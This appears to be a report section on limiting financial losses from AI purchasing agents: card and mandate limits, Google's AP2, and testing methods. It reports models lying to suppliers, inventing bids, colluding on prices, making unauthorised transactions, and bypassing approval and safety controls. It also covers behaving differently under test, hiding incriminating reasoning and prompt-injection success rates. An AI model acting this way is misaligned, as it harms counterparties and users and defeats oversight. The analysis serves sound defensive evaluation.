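An outsider can also use prompt injection to make an agent ignore an instruction. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the guide to Google's AP2, assumes that nobody can prevent this and treats every AI model as a potential attacker. A card limit still works because the bank's payment system compares the payment with the limit. If the limit is $2,500, the bank declines a $20,000 payment, whatever led the agent to attempt it.

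The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's IMDA, also recommends building limits into the systems around an agent, because the agent may bypass or "forget" instructions in its prompt.

The limit also has to be one that the agent can't change or bypass. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database used an access token it had found on disk. A card limit doesn't cap a purchasing agent's spending if the agent can log in to the firm's bank and raise it.

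### Limits on the money

A deployer should start by giving the agent its own account or card, holding only what the deployer can afford to lose. The balance caps the total loss, provided the account can't borrow, buy on credit or refill itself automatically. The balance can also grow, as Lobstar Wilde's did when strangers added tokens to its wallet, so the deployer should regularly move any surplus out.

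Limits on the size of each order and on the daily total come next. A per-order limit stops an order with an extra zero, and a daily limit stops an agent that keeps repeating a small order. For computing, it also helps to limit the number of requests. A cap of 300 requests an hour would have kept the runaway ledger agent's $50,000 cloud bill to about $1,000.

None of these limits catches a steady run of slightly bad purchases. An agent that overpays by $5 on every $50 order can stay within all of them for months.

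### Limits on sellers, assets and prices

A list of approved sellers stops payments to strangers and fake shops, and would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's gift. It doesn't stop a bad deal with an approved seller, and a firm that approves a large online marketplace may be approving thousands of sellers it knows nothing about. A similar list for trading can limit an agent to ordinary shares, excluding riskier assets such as options.

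A price band rejects any order priced too far from a reference, for instance more than 10% from what the firm last paid. It would have blocked the trades at 250 times the market rate in *Quoine*, but it can't catch an order for too many units at the right price. It also depends on a correct reference price, which Citigroup didn't have, so it should reject every order when that price is missing or absurd.

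### Approval, delay, logs and shutdown

IMDA suggests requiring human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or out of the ordinary, and letting users set the amount above which a purchase needs their approval. If the approver can't be reached, the system should refuse the order, because otherwise an agent working at night could place these orders without approval.

A delay before an order becomes final gives someone time to cancel it. Railway now delays deletions for this reason, and a buyer can get a similar result by negotiating a right to cancel or choosing sellers that accept returns. A delay only helps if someone looks at the order before it becomes final, and it helps much less in trading, because the price moves while the order waits.

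An activity log helps people notice a problem sooner and work out later what happened, though it doesn't stop anything itself. It should include the orders that the limits blocked, since a series of rejected $20,000 orders is a good early warning. The agent should not be able to edit the log. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose agent runs its payroll, records each step and each blocked action in a tamper-proof log, according to IMDA.

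The last safeguard is a shutdown that doesn't rely on the agent. Telling a malfunctioning agent to stop may not work, and an agent that has crashed may leave orders open. The bank or broker should be able to cut off the agent's access and cancel those orders. Goodwin advises providers to make sure that withdrawing an agent's authority takes effect before its next transaction. A firm should also decide in advance who may shut the agent down, because a fault can lose a lot of money every minute, as one did at Knight Capital. A shutdown doesn't reverse completed orders, so someone still has to return the goods or sell the shares.

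### How large a loss the limits allow

Without a spending limit, the most an agent can spend by mistake is the size of each order, times the number of orders an hour, times the hours before someone notices. An agent that can place ten $500 orders an hour can lose $30,000 if its errors go unnoticed for six hours. A $2,000 daily limit cuts that loss to $2,000.

But if the limit resets at midnight, a fault that runs from 9 p.m. to 3 a.m. lets the agent spend $2,000 on each date, or $4,000 in total. A fault that runs from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday lasts 64 hours but touches four dates, so the agent can spend $8,000.

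| Limits in place | Six hours in one day | Six hours across midnight | Friday evening to Monday morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | $30,000 | $320,000 |
| $2,000 a day | $2,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| $2,000 a day, from an account holding $5,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 |

A limit on any 24-hour period, rather than on each calendar day, would keep the middle column at $2,000. Noticing the fault an hour sooner saves $5,000 when there is no daily limit, but it may save nothing when there is one, because the agent can reach the limit in 24 minutes.

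These figures assume that everything the agent buys is worthless. That is roughly true of unwanted computing time, but the firm with 450 surplus parts recovered 62.5% of what it paid for them. If the agent can borrow, the figures may instead be too low, because the loss can exceed the money in the account, as the two customers in *Quoine* found.

A sensible limit is normal spending plus some room. Terminal 3 caps its agent's monthly bank transfer at the total of base salaries plus a margin, which it sets before each run. The firm's usual order of 50 parts at $40 each costs $2,000, so a limit of that amount would block the order after any price rise. A $2,500 limit leaves room for a 25% increase. At $40 each, the agent could then order at most 62 parts. Reselling the 12 surplus parts at $25 each would cost the firm $180, compared with $6,750 for the order of 500.

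### A signed mandate, step by step

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) attaches limits to the purchase itself. A mandate is a signed digital record of what an agent may buy or pay, within what limits. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines one mandate that covers the goods, which the merchant checks, and another that covers the money, which the payment companies check. Google added purchases made in the user's absence in this version. An order for 50 parts could work like this:

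1. The agent drafts both mandates. They allow 50 units of one part, from one named supplier, for at most $2,500, before Friday.
2. An approval screen shows the draft to the firm's purchasing manager. The screen runs on ordinary code, with no AI model involved. The manager confirms with a fingerprint, and the software signs the mandates.
3. The agent fills a cart at the supplier's shop. The supplier signs the cart, which fixes the goods and the price.
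4. The agent signs a second pair of mandates for that exact cart, using its own digital key. A code calculated from the cart's contents links the mandates to it, so nobody can reuse them for a different cart.
5. The company that holds the firm's card details compares the payment with the manager's limits. If it passes, the company releases a payment token for this purchase.
6. The supplier compares the cart with the manager's limits, and its payment processor checks the payment.
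7. The supplier and the processor return signed receipts.

If the agent put 500 parts in the cart, the payment would fail at step 5 because $20,000 is more than $2,500. The cart would also fail at step 6 because the quantity has to match exactly. These checks must all run in ordinary code, even at a company that uses AI to talk to customers.

The weakest point is step 1, because the agent writes the draft. If it misreads the request and writes 500 parts and $25,000, only the manager can catch the mistake. Confusing units is another danger, as it was for Citigroup's trader. AP2's rules express the maximum payment in whole cents. One example follows this rule and gives a $200 limit as 20000, but another gives a maximum of 100.50. Software that read 20000 as dollars would allow 100 times the intended limit.

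A firm should also ask its payment company whether an agent can use a mandate twice. The protocol forbids agents from making overlapping purchases under one mandate, but it permits rather than requires payment companies to reject them.

### How the card networks' tokens differ

Card networks control agents' payments mainly through tokens, which are substitute card numbers. Mastercard, for example, gives them to registered agents. A token keeps the real card number away from the agent, and the bank can cancel the token without replacing the customer's card. Visa also requires the companies behind the agents to register. Goodwin thinks that following the networks' rules probably protects a company from their fines, but not from a customer's claim that the agent exceeded its authority.

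A token and a mandate can work together, since the network can issue the token after checking the payment mandate. But they catch different mistakes. The payment side usually receives the amount and the merchant, not the contents of the cart. If the agent spends $2,000 on the wrong part, a token with a $2,500 limit would allow the payment, while a mandate that names the part would stop it.

The two approaches may converge. Mastercard and Google have developed Verifiable Intent, which Google describes as a tamper-proof log of the actions a user has authorised. In April, the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins, announced that it would draw on both AP2 and Verifiable Intent to write common specifications (FIDO Alliance, 2026). It says that members from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments group.

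### What a mandate proves in a dispute

A user can use the mandates and receipts to show what limits they approved, what the merchant offered and whether the purchase stayed within the limits. Suppose an agent with a $400 mandate books the $900 flight from the earlier example. The records would show that the merchant or a payment company skipped a check. That gives the user a much better argument than a chat transcript. The user may also have a better claim that the payment was unauthorised, though AP2 leaves others to decide who pays.

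A mandate can't prove that a purchase was wise. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight that matches everything the user specified but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user can argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition, but nobody wrote it down, so the mandate mostly helps the airline. AP2's standard limits cover things a computer can easily compare, such as amounts, sellers, items, quantities and dates, but they can't express "good" or "sensible".

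A signature also doesn't prove that the user read the screen. AP2 allows the agent's provider to run the approval screen and sign the mandate with the provider's own key. If the user later sues the provider, the main evidence of what the user approved will come from the provider itself. A mandate signed through an independent wallet or the user's bank would be more convincing evidence.

### What limits and approvals cost

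Limits block good purchases as well as bad ones. Suppose that one night a supplier offers 100 of the firm's usual parts at $28 each. The order comes to $2,800, so the $2,500 limit blocks it, and the firm later pays $40 each for the same parts, or $1,200 more in total. If this happened six times a year, the limit would cost the firm $7,200 a year, more than it lost on the order for 500. A firm that often sees such offers should set a higher limit or have someone available to approve exceptions.

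In computing work, a spending limit can leave a job half done. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment that compared two ways of dividing a fixed budget among the stages of a project. In one, an AI model divided the money itself. In the other, the model only estimated how much each stage would improve with more money, and a conventional algorithm divided the budget. The second method preserved more of the quality that an unlimited budget would have bought, and its advantage grew as the budget fell from 80% to 30% of what the project would cost without a limit. A tight limit is therefore less wasteful if the system plans for it from the start.

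Approvals take up people's time. If an agent places 200 orders a month and each takes two minutes to review, reviewing them all takes nearly seven hours. If only the orders above an approval threshold need review, and there are ten of them, that takes 20 minutes.

People also stop reading approval requests, as happened with the warnings at Citigroup and Knight. The people there were professionals handling very large sums, so a shopper approving a tenth grocery order is unlikely to be more careful.

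IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals, and how long they take. Very few rejections or very fast answers may mean that reviewers are approving everything. But if only one order in 200 is wrong, even a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of them. In that case, response time is more informative than the rejection rate. Occasionally adding an obviously bad order, to see whether anyone stops it, is also more informative.

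Asking staff for approval less often also helps. Dayos, an automation company cited in IMDA's framework, sorted its internal IT requests by how serious a mistake would be and whether staff could undo it. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30% and is barred from handling the remaining 10%. A firm might similarly let an agent place a returnable $50 order on its own, require approval for a $3,000 order and ban any purchase that commits the firm for years.

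### What Robinhood offers and FINRA advises

Robinhood offers several of these safeguards. According to InvestmentNews, a customer's agent can trade only with money in a separate account, and the customer gets a notification after each trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap. For purchases, the agent gets a virtual card with a spending limit, and the customer can choose to approve every charge. The protection for trades is looser. Agents show previews "where appropriate", and InvestmentNews lists no cap on trade size or daily losses. The main limit on trading losses is therefore the amount deposited, and a customer who moves $30,000 into the account could lose all of it.

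FINRA is more cautious about the agents that brokers use themselves. In its 2027 oversight report, it suggests practices that include narrow access to systems, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*).

Brokers let customers' agents trade, although FINRA suggests that brokers keep their own agents away from trading systems. A customer's agent can reach only that customer's deposit, whereas a broker's internal agent might reach thousands of accounts. FINRA's suggestions are not binding, and they do not give Robinhood's customers a right to any particular limit.

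### Which safeguard would have stopped the order for 500 units

| Safeguard | Effect on the order |
|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | None; the firm had already told the agent to buy 50 |
| Separate account holding $5,000 | Stops it, if the seller requires payment before shipping |
| $2,500 limit per order on the card | Stops it, on the same condition |
| Approved sellers | None, if the seller was on the list |
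| Price band | None; $40 was the right price |
| Human approval above $2,500 | Stops it, if the approver notices the extra zero |
| 24-hour delay | Stops it, if someone checks the order in time |
| Log and shutdown | None on this order; may prevent a second |
| Mandate for 50 units | Stops it, unless the agent wrote 500 in the mandate and nobody noticed |

The limit per order is the cheapest of these and depends least on people paying attention, but it works less well when suppliers sell on credit. Many suppliers ship first and send an invoice payable in 30 days, so the bank has no payment to decline when the agent places the order, and the firm may already owe $20,000 by the time the invoice arrives. A firm that buys on credit should also enforce the limit in its ordering software, which can reject the order before the supplier sees it. It should also tell the supplier about the limit in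 writing, so that the agent does not appear to have authority for a larger order.

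## How to test an agent for financial loss

A $2,500 limit on each order caps how much a firm's purchasing agent can lose on one order, but the firm still doesn't know how often the agent will get an order wrong or how much it will overpay on orders within the limit. Testing can estimate both before the agent spends real money.

### What to measure

The main result of a test should be an amount of money. For a purchase, this is the overpayment on the units the firm needed plus the loss on any surplus. The overpayment is the price paid minus a benchmark price, multiplied by the number of units needed. The loss on the surplus is the price paid minus the resale price, multiplied by the number of surplus units. In the order for 500 parts instead of 50, the firm paid the benchmark price of $40 but lost $15 on each of the 450 surplus parts, or $6,750 in total. If it had ordered the right 50 parts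 at $46 each, it would have overpaid by $300.

The measured loss depends heavily on which price the agent is compared with. Suppose the agent pays $42 a part when the list price is $45, the firm last paid $40 and another supplier is offering $38. On 50 parts, the agent has saved $150 against the list price, lost $100 against the last order and lost $200 against the best offer. A provider advertising its agent has a reason to choose the list price. A firm deciding whether to replace a human buyer should use the price that buyer would have paid.

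Averages can hide the losses that matter most. An agent that wastes $50 on every order has the same average loss as one that wastes $5,000 on one order in 100, but a small firm may survive the first and not the second. The tester should also report the largest loss and the share of runs that lost more than the firm could absorb. Breaches of the agent's limits are worth counting separately, even when they cost almost nothing, because the next one may cost much more.

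The results should also include the other side's losses. If an agent saves its firm $300 by lying to a supplier, the supplier loses $300 and may have a claim for fraud.

### Agents that break their budgets

In Zhu, Sun and colleagues' *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), AI agents bargained with each other over electronic devices, vehicles and property. The buyer's agent was not to exceed its budget. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and was not to sell below it. They exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds.

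Nine models, from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o3, acted as both buyer and seller against one another and against themselves. Each pair negotiated over 50 products at five budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget no acceptable deal existed, so the agents should have walked away.

| Rate | What counts as a failure | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Budget breach | Buyer accepts a price above its budget | All negotiations |
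| Sale at a loss | Seller agrees to a price below the wholesale cost | All negotiations |
| Overpayment | Buyer pays more than the retail price | Completed deals |
| Deadlock | Agents reach 30 rounds without a deal or a refusal | All negotiations |

Qwen2.5-7B broke its limits most often. It exceeded its budget in 11.76% of negotiations and sold at a loss in 7.91%. For o3, the figures were 2.73% and 0.46%.

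These rates are percentages of all negotiations, so they make an agent that rarely closes a deal look safer than it is. o3, for example, closed fewer sales than average. If a seller's agent makes 400 deals in 1,000 negotiations and 20 are below cost, its rate is 2% of negotiations but 5% of deals.

The overall breach rate also depends on the mix of budgets tested. Every breach came from the three budgets below the retail price, and across those three, Qwen2.5-7B's rate works out to nearly 20%. An AI model estimated the wholesale costs and judged when a buyer had accepted, so some of the failures may be scoring errors.

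Overpayment mostly happened when the budget was generous. Sellers' agents often asked early how much the buyer could spend, and many buyers' agents told them, despite instructions to keep the figure private unless necessary. The sellers' agents then quoted a price close to the budget. The two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never paid more than retail.

Buyers' agents also won smaller discounts as their budgets rose, and the highest and lowest average discounts differed by nearly nine percentage points. Some of that gap may arise because a buyer with a small budget can complete only cheap purchases without exceeding it. Still, a firm could reasonably enforce its $2,500 limit on the card and give the agent a lower target.

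### Unapproved purchases by newer models

All of those models are now old. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has newer results for a related failure, in which an agent makes a transaction its user didn't authorise. OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace software, including email, web browsers and sales tools. It deliberately made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely.

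OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of written instructions about when the agent must ask for approval. Users get the policy by default.

| Model | Unauthorised transactions without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

Astra is clearly better than the earlier models when it isn't reminded to ask for authorisation. With the policy, the gap is much smaller, and Astra still makes unauthorised transactions at a rate of 4.3%. Ordinary shopping is easier than these tasks, so this rate doesn't predict how often a typical user will lose money. But because the policy is only an instruction, the result supports enforcing limits outside the model.

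Testers also need to find out how an agent behaves when someone tries to manipulate it. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran 1,810 known prompt-injection attacks against OpenAI's models. The attackers' aims included unauthorised payments and data theft. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. In OpenAI's own automated tests, Astra resisted hidden instructions 99.79% of the time, a failure rate of 0.21% per query. If every query carried that risk independently, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. A single-attempt failure rate is therefore a poor measure of the risk for an agent that reads thousands of web pages.

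### What it costs to have the weaker agent

An agent can stay within its budget and still get a bad deal because the other side's agent bargains better. Zhu and colleagues measured this by comparing pairings of models on the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent. When two copies of DeepSeek-R1 bargained, the average discount was 6.11%. Buyers using weaker models paid about 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did, while sellers using weaker models received between 7% and 14% less.

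A larger discount can reduce a seller's profit by a much greater percentage than it reduces the price. One of the products was a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale cost of $21,596. At a 6.11% discount, the dealer would make about $3,750. GPT-3.5 gave DeepSeek-R1 an average discount of 17.35%. At that discount, the price would be 12% lower and the dealer would make about $715, or 81% less.

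Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) suggests that newer models have not removed this disadvantage. In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and had Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them. The agents learned from a short interview what each person wanted, then agreed to deals without checking back. The employees exchanged the goods from one run, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

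Anthropic also ran three copies of the market without carrying out the deals. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was $20.05, so having the weaker agent cost sellers roughly 13% of the average price and buyers roughly 12%. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

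The $2.45 estimate of the gap adjusts for the item, so it is more reliable than the wider gap in raw average prices. Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers an average of $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both sides used Opus, but the two groups didn't buy the same things. Even the $2.45 estimate may be slightly too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

The participants didn't notice the difference, and rated the fairness of Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where four meant fair to both sides. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. A provider therefore can't rely on complaints to find out that its agent bargains badly, and a user probably can't fix the problem by telling the agent to bargain harder.

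One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. A purchase like that can pass every test of price and budget, so a tester should also check whether the user wanted the item.

### Sellers who can guess what a buyer would pay

A seller's agent may be able to infer a buyer's budget without asking. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) tested this in 720 short conversations in which a buyer's agent shopped for headphones. In half, the agent had a description of its customer, such as a consultant who takes long flights, but not the customer's budget. In the other half, it had the budget and strict instructions to keep it secret. The customers' maximum prices ranged from $50 to $500. A separate AI model read each conversation and estimated the customer's maximum.

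With a description of the customer, the estimates rose by $1.00 for every $1 increase in the true maximum, and the average error was $48. With a secret budget, they rose by only $0.21, and the average error was $92. Removing clues about the customer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the transcripts reduced the $1.00 only to $0.93. The agent still revealed the customer's maximum through the features it asked about and the price differences it expressed concern about.

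Nobody in the experiment paid a higher price as a result, so it shows an opportunity for sellers rather than an actual loss. A loss could occur if a shop that normally charges $200 for headphones worked out that one customer would pay $300 and quoted that customer $280. The customer's agent would stay within budget but overpay by $80. To detect this, a tester can send agents with different customer descriptions to the same seller for the same product and compare the quotes.

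The experiment also suggests that a user who cares about price should give the agent a confidential number and as little personal detail as the task allows. However, an agent that knows less about its user will choose less suitable products.

Tests should also cover how the agent searches for a seller. An agent that bargains the first seller down from $45 to $42 looks successful in a bargaining test, even if it never found the seller offering $38. In 2025, Microsoft researchers released an open-source simulated marketplace that covers both searching and buying.

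### A year of running a vending machine

Some failures appear only after hundreds of decisions. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine. They had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee, each of which was simple on its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong, for instance after it misread a delivery schedule.

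Andon Labs, the company behind the test, has since made it harder by adding dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the agent's bank balance after a simulated year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a person with a good strategy could make about $63,000, and Epoch AI reports that even the top models earn only a small fraction of that. The test is also unusually long. A slide reproduced by AI Engineer (2026) lists about 2,000 turns per run, compared with 175 or fewer for the other tests on the slide.

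Five runs are enough to rank models roughly, but not to find rare disasters. If an agent goes badly wrong in one run out of 20, there is a 77% chance that none of the five runs will show it.

Newer models pose a different problem because they sometimes make money dishonestly. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described how Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a rival had quoted a lower price. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 joined price-fixing schemes in 9 of 12 runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to fix prices.

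In August, Claude Opus 5 set a record in a version of the test where several agents compete, with an average final balance of $11,182. It did so partly by inventing bids from suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). The competing agents also agreed on prices by email. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and was soon selling below it, as Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports. (The $63,000 estimate is for the version without competitors, so it isn't a fair comparison for Opus 5's balance.)

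If a test scores an agent by its final bank balance, a dollar gained by lying to a supplier raises the score as much as a dollar earned from a customer. A firm that chooses an agent by that score could pick one that shifts losses onto suppliers and customers, and then face claims from them. Tracking each party's gains and losses separately would show where the money came from.

### Designing a test for a purchasing agent

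A firm can start with a copy of its ordering system that has the real catalogue, past prices and error messages but cannot place or pay for orders. It can then add the kinds of problems that cause losses.

| What the tester changes | Example | Failure it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Units | The supplier sells the part in packs of ten | Agent orders 50 packs, or 500 parts |
| Instructions | "Reorder the usual", just after an unusually large order | Wrong quantity |
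| Tools | The checkout shows an error although the order went through | Agent orders again |
| Counterparty | The seller's agent runs on a stronger model | Overpayment |
| Honesty | The seller falsely claims that stock is running out | Overpayment, or a surplus |
| Length | Agent places 200 orders over a simulated month | Agent loses track of stock or spending |

The tester should write down the right answer to every scenario beforehand. In some scenarios, the right answer should be to buy nothing or to ask a person. The test should also include offers that the agent ought to accept, and count the ones it misses, because an agent that refuses every offer is useless even though it never loses money on a purchase.

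An AI model can respond differently to identical inputs, so each scenario needs repeated runs. To compare two agents, the tester should give them the same tasks with the same sellers. Anthropic compared Opus and Haiku this way on the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other. Opus got $3.64 more on average, and matching the items kept a few expensive ones from distorting the result.

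The whole test is worth running both without the firm's safeguards, to measure how often the agent makes mistakes, and with them, to measure how much money those mistakes still cost. The firm should repeat the test when the provider changes the underlying model, since the old results may no longer apply.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the agent completes 3,000 test orders without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The firm can therefore rule out a failure rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence, but not one just below that. Dividing three by the number of runs without a failure gives approximately the same limit.

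A provider with many customers might handle a million orders a year. At a rate of 0.1%, 1,000 of those orders would be bad, and at $6,750 each they would cost $6.75 million. The true cost may be far lower, or nothing, but the test does not rule out a cost of up to about $6.75 million. A firm that places 200 orders a month would expect at most 2.4 bad orders a year, costing $16,200.

A few failures raise the limit quickly.

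| Failures in 3,000 runs | Observed rate | Highest rate not ruled out | Cost of a million orders at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% | $6.75 million |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% | $10.7 million |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% | $17.4 million |

Reducing the size of each loss is often cheaper than more testing. With the $2,500 limit on each order, the firm's worst quantity mistake cost $180. If the limit always works, 1,000 such mistakes cost $180,000 instead of $6.75 million. The firm would need about 112,500 clean runs to get the same assurance from testing alone.

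The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, and in practice they often aren't. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each. If the agent always passes or always fails a given scenario, the repeats add no information. The firm has in effect tested 30 cases, so it can rule out only a failure rate above about 10%.

In most tests, repeats of the same scenario are partly correlated. A common correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of repeats per scenario and *r* is the correlation between them. With 100 repeats and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, so 3,000 runs give about as much information as 275 independent runs. The highest rate not ruled out is then about 1.1%, and the possible cost over a million orders is about $73 million. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore usually write more scenarios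 and repeat each one fewer times.

Even 3,000 independent runs measure the agent's failure rate only for the kinds of order in the test. The real failure rate can be well above 0.1% if customers make more unusual requests or if criminals search for a scenario in which the agent fails.

### What simulations miss

Real sellers adapt to the agents they deal with. Once many customers use the same agent, a dishonest seller can profit from studying it, whereas the sellers in a simulation have nothing to gain. An agent may therefore perform better in tests than in real use, and the gap could widen over time.

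Simulations also tend to stop at the purchase. A European consumer can often return an unwanted coat, so counting its full price would overstate the loss. But loss counts usually leave out the hours people spend on returns and complaints.

Real trials avoid some of these problems but are usually small. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with AI agents choosing the stock, prices and suppliers. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports more than $14,000 in sales. If the average sale was $5, that is about 2,800 sales. Even if none of them had failed, the true failure rate could still be about 0.1%. Project Vend, a shop in Anthropic's office, was also small.

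A firm can test the agent under more realistic conditions at little risk by having it draft orders for a few months while staff keep placing the real ones. The firm can then compare the two sets of orders to measure directly what the agent would have cost. After that, it can let the agent buy with a low spending limit and raise the limit as the evidence builds up.

A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. During one simulation, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. That suggests it might behave better with real customers, but a model that recognises a safety test might just as easily behave better in the test than outside it. In September, OpenAI revised its report on Astra to stress that an absence of failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

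The model's written reasoning can help a tester spot when an agent recognizes a test, but it is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its reasoning text than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Testers should score what the agent bought and paid, and treat its explanations only as clues. They can also mix copies of real past orders with invented ones. If the agent makes fewer mistakes on the orders that look invented, the firm should rely on the results for the real ones.

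### What developers publish about money lost

Developers' safety reports contain some useful evidence on spending, but the main figures are hard to turn into dollars. OpenAI's table counts unauthorised transactions, whatever their size. At Astra's rate of 4.3%, 1,000 equally difficult tasks would produce 43 unauthorised transactions. The total would be $860 if each cost $20, or $86,000 if each cost $2,000.

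Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 included results from Vending-Bench, which measures how much money the agent's own business made, but not what customers or suppliers lost. The September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5.1, lists sections on prompt injection, misuse and professional tasks. Its table of contents has no heading for Vending-Bench or for users' financial losses.

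The September card reports some behaviour that matters for spending. Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to ignore an explicit constraint, but somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to believe an unproven claim of authorisation. Anthropic's monitoring also found cases in which the model worked around safety controls or broken permission checks, sometimes after overstating what the user had allowed. These and a related kind of violation occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. At that rate, a million responses could include nearly 100 cases, and a firm would want to know whether any of them involved a payment.

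Model developers can fairly say that the size of a loss depends on what the customer uses the agent for, since the same error might waste $30 on groceries or $20,000 on parts. A company that provides a shopping or purchasing agent has less of an excuse for not publishing loss figures, because it knows what its agent buys. It could publish the number of purchases, the share that customers disputed or returned as the agent's mistake, the typical and largest losses, and the results of a standard test for each new version. Customers could then compare the likely losses with the subscription price, and insurers could set premiums with less guesswork.

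## How the remaining loss should be divided

Suppose the seller of the 500 parts had no reason to suspect a mistake, the bank owes no refund, the provider's terms limit its liability to $240 and the firm's insurance doesn't cover the order. The firm then bears nearly all of its $6,750 loss. Lawmakers could leave the loss with the firm or move it to someone else. Their choice also affects how often such losses happen, because whoever expects to pay has a reason to prevent mistakes.

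### The principal, who chose to delegate

A firm that sends an inexperienced employee to buy parts pays for the employee's mistakes. It would be odd if the firm could avoid those costs by using an AI agent instead, since it keeps whatever the agent saves. The firm can also limit the loss easily by capping each order, and it knows better than anyone what it normally buys. If it expected full compensation, it would have less reason to set the cap.

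An American appeals court recently took a similar view of who is acting when it lifted an injunction that Amazon had won against Comet, Perplexity's shopping agent. Under the federal computer-hacking statute, the court treated the user who directs the agent as the person accessing Amazon's systems, according to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). The case was about access to a website, so it doesn't decide who pays for a wrong order.

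But a careful principal can still lose money. IMDA describes an agent that had written a fix for a bug in a company's software and needed approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent bypassed the approval step and installed the fix. The company already had a sensible safeguard, so if the fix had cost it money, it would have learned little from bearing the loss except to stop using the agent.

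### The provider, who can fix a fault for everyone

A provider can fix a fault once for all its customers and spread the cost of the remaining mistakes across them. If a million customers suffer 200 losses of $6,750 in a year, full compensation costs $1.35 million, or $1.35 per customer. Most customers would hardly notice that price rise, while one such loss could put a small firm in serious trouble.

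The main objection is that careful customers would pay for careless ones. Suppose 100,000 of the million customers write vague instructions and suffer 150 of the 200 losses. Those customers cost the provider about $10.13 each, and the other 900,000 cost it about 38 cents each, yet everyone pays the same $1.35. The provider could charge more for risky uses, but only if it can identify them.

The provider may also be unable to repair a fault in a model it rents. Some of the lawyers IMDA convened wanted the model's developer to build in strong safeguards, while others would expect it to deal only with general risks, such as invented facts. A provider that has compensated its customers could try to recover the money from the developer, but a small provider may have had to accept the developer's terms.

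### Banks, brokers and merchants, who can stop the payment

A bank or broker can block a payment or trade before the money leaves the account, even if it had nothing to do with the agent's mistake. Banks already screen payments for fraud, partly because they often have to refund the victims. Making them pay for agents' mistakes would give them a similar reason to look for orders with an extra zero.

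An unwanted purchase can look exactly like a wanted one. Suppose the million users' agents make 10 million purchases a year, and a bank's filter catches half of the 200 bad ones, saving $675,000. If the filter also stops 1% of the good purchases, or about 100,000, the delays and lost sales cost $1 million at $10 per purchase. A bank that had to pay for every mistake might also refuse to deal with agents at all.

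The case for making the bank bear the loss is much stronger when the bank knows the user's limit. If a signed mandate allows $2,500 and the bank lets $20,000 through, the bank could have prevented the loss by comparing the two amounts, so it makes sense for the bank to bear it. The same applies to a broker that ignores a customer's order limit.

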